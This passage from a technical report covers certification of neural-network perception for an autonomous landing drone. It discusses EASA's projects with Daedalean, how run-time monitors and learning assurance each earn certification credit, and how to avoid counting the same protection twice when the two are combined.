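There appears to be no public case in which the FAA or EASA has given a neural perception function certification credit for a run-time monitor. The best-known candidate is the work of Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the report by Cima and colleagues. Daedalean completed two joint projects with EASA, one on a camera system that guides landings (July 2019 to March 2020) and one on a camera system that detects other aircraft (July 2020 to May 2021).

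These research contracts produced the W-shaped process and helped EASA write its guidance. The landing system became one of the worked examples in the concept paper, as did an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. But the 2024 report contains a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of any future approval, so the projects earned no certification credit and an applicant can cite them only for their methods.

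Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several aircraft and equipment makers had applied to EASA for approval of machine-learning systems, with the first formal approvals expected by the end of 2025. They do not identify the systems or say whether any involves perception. An applicant who hears of such an approval should ask for its assurance level, its operating conditions and the objective that each piece of evidence satisfied, because approval of a level D advisory display would be a weak precedent for a landing drone.

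### Combining credit from architecture and learning assurance

An RTA architecture and learning assurance support different claims:

| | Architecture | Learning assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drone stays safe when the network is wrong | The network is seldom wrong in the stated conditions |
| Main evidence | Independent inputs, a valid threshold and a working recovery | Suitable data, controlled training and tests on separate images |
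| What defeats it | A cause that misleads both network and monitor, or the lack of a safe recovery | A condition missing from the requirements or the data |
| After retraining | Mostly survives if the monitor is separate | Needs renewal |

The simplest way to combine architectural mitigation with learning assurance is in sequence. The architecture determines the network's assurance level, and learning assurance then supplies the evidence for that level. If the authority accepts that the drone's monitor lowers the network's level from A to C, the applicant still has to meet every objective for C. Using the monitor again to excuse some of those objectives would count the same protection twice.

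The applicant can also divide the work by type of failure, using the architecture to handle wrong answers and learning assurance to limit missing ones, because a network that performs well in the stated conditions will rarely cause a go-around. Both need the same description of those conditions. If the training images cover visibility down to 5 kilometres, an assured instrument should stop the drone from using the network when visibility is lower.

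The drone's target of 1 undetected error in 10 million landings depends on both the network's error rate and the monitor's miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If the authority gives no credit for the network's accuracy, the applicant has to assume that the network could be dangerously wrong on any landing, and the monitor alone limits undetected errors to 1 in 1,000 landings. To claim 1 in 10 million, the applicant would have to propose a way to turn the network's test results into an error rate that the authority accepts.

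The better figure also requires the monitor's misses to be independent of the network's errors. This is harder to ensure when one team prepares both parts of the case. The drone's team should set the monitor's limits from the satellite receiver's error budget and the runway survey, not from the training images, and test those limits on approaches that the network's developers have never seen.
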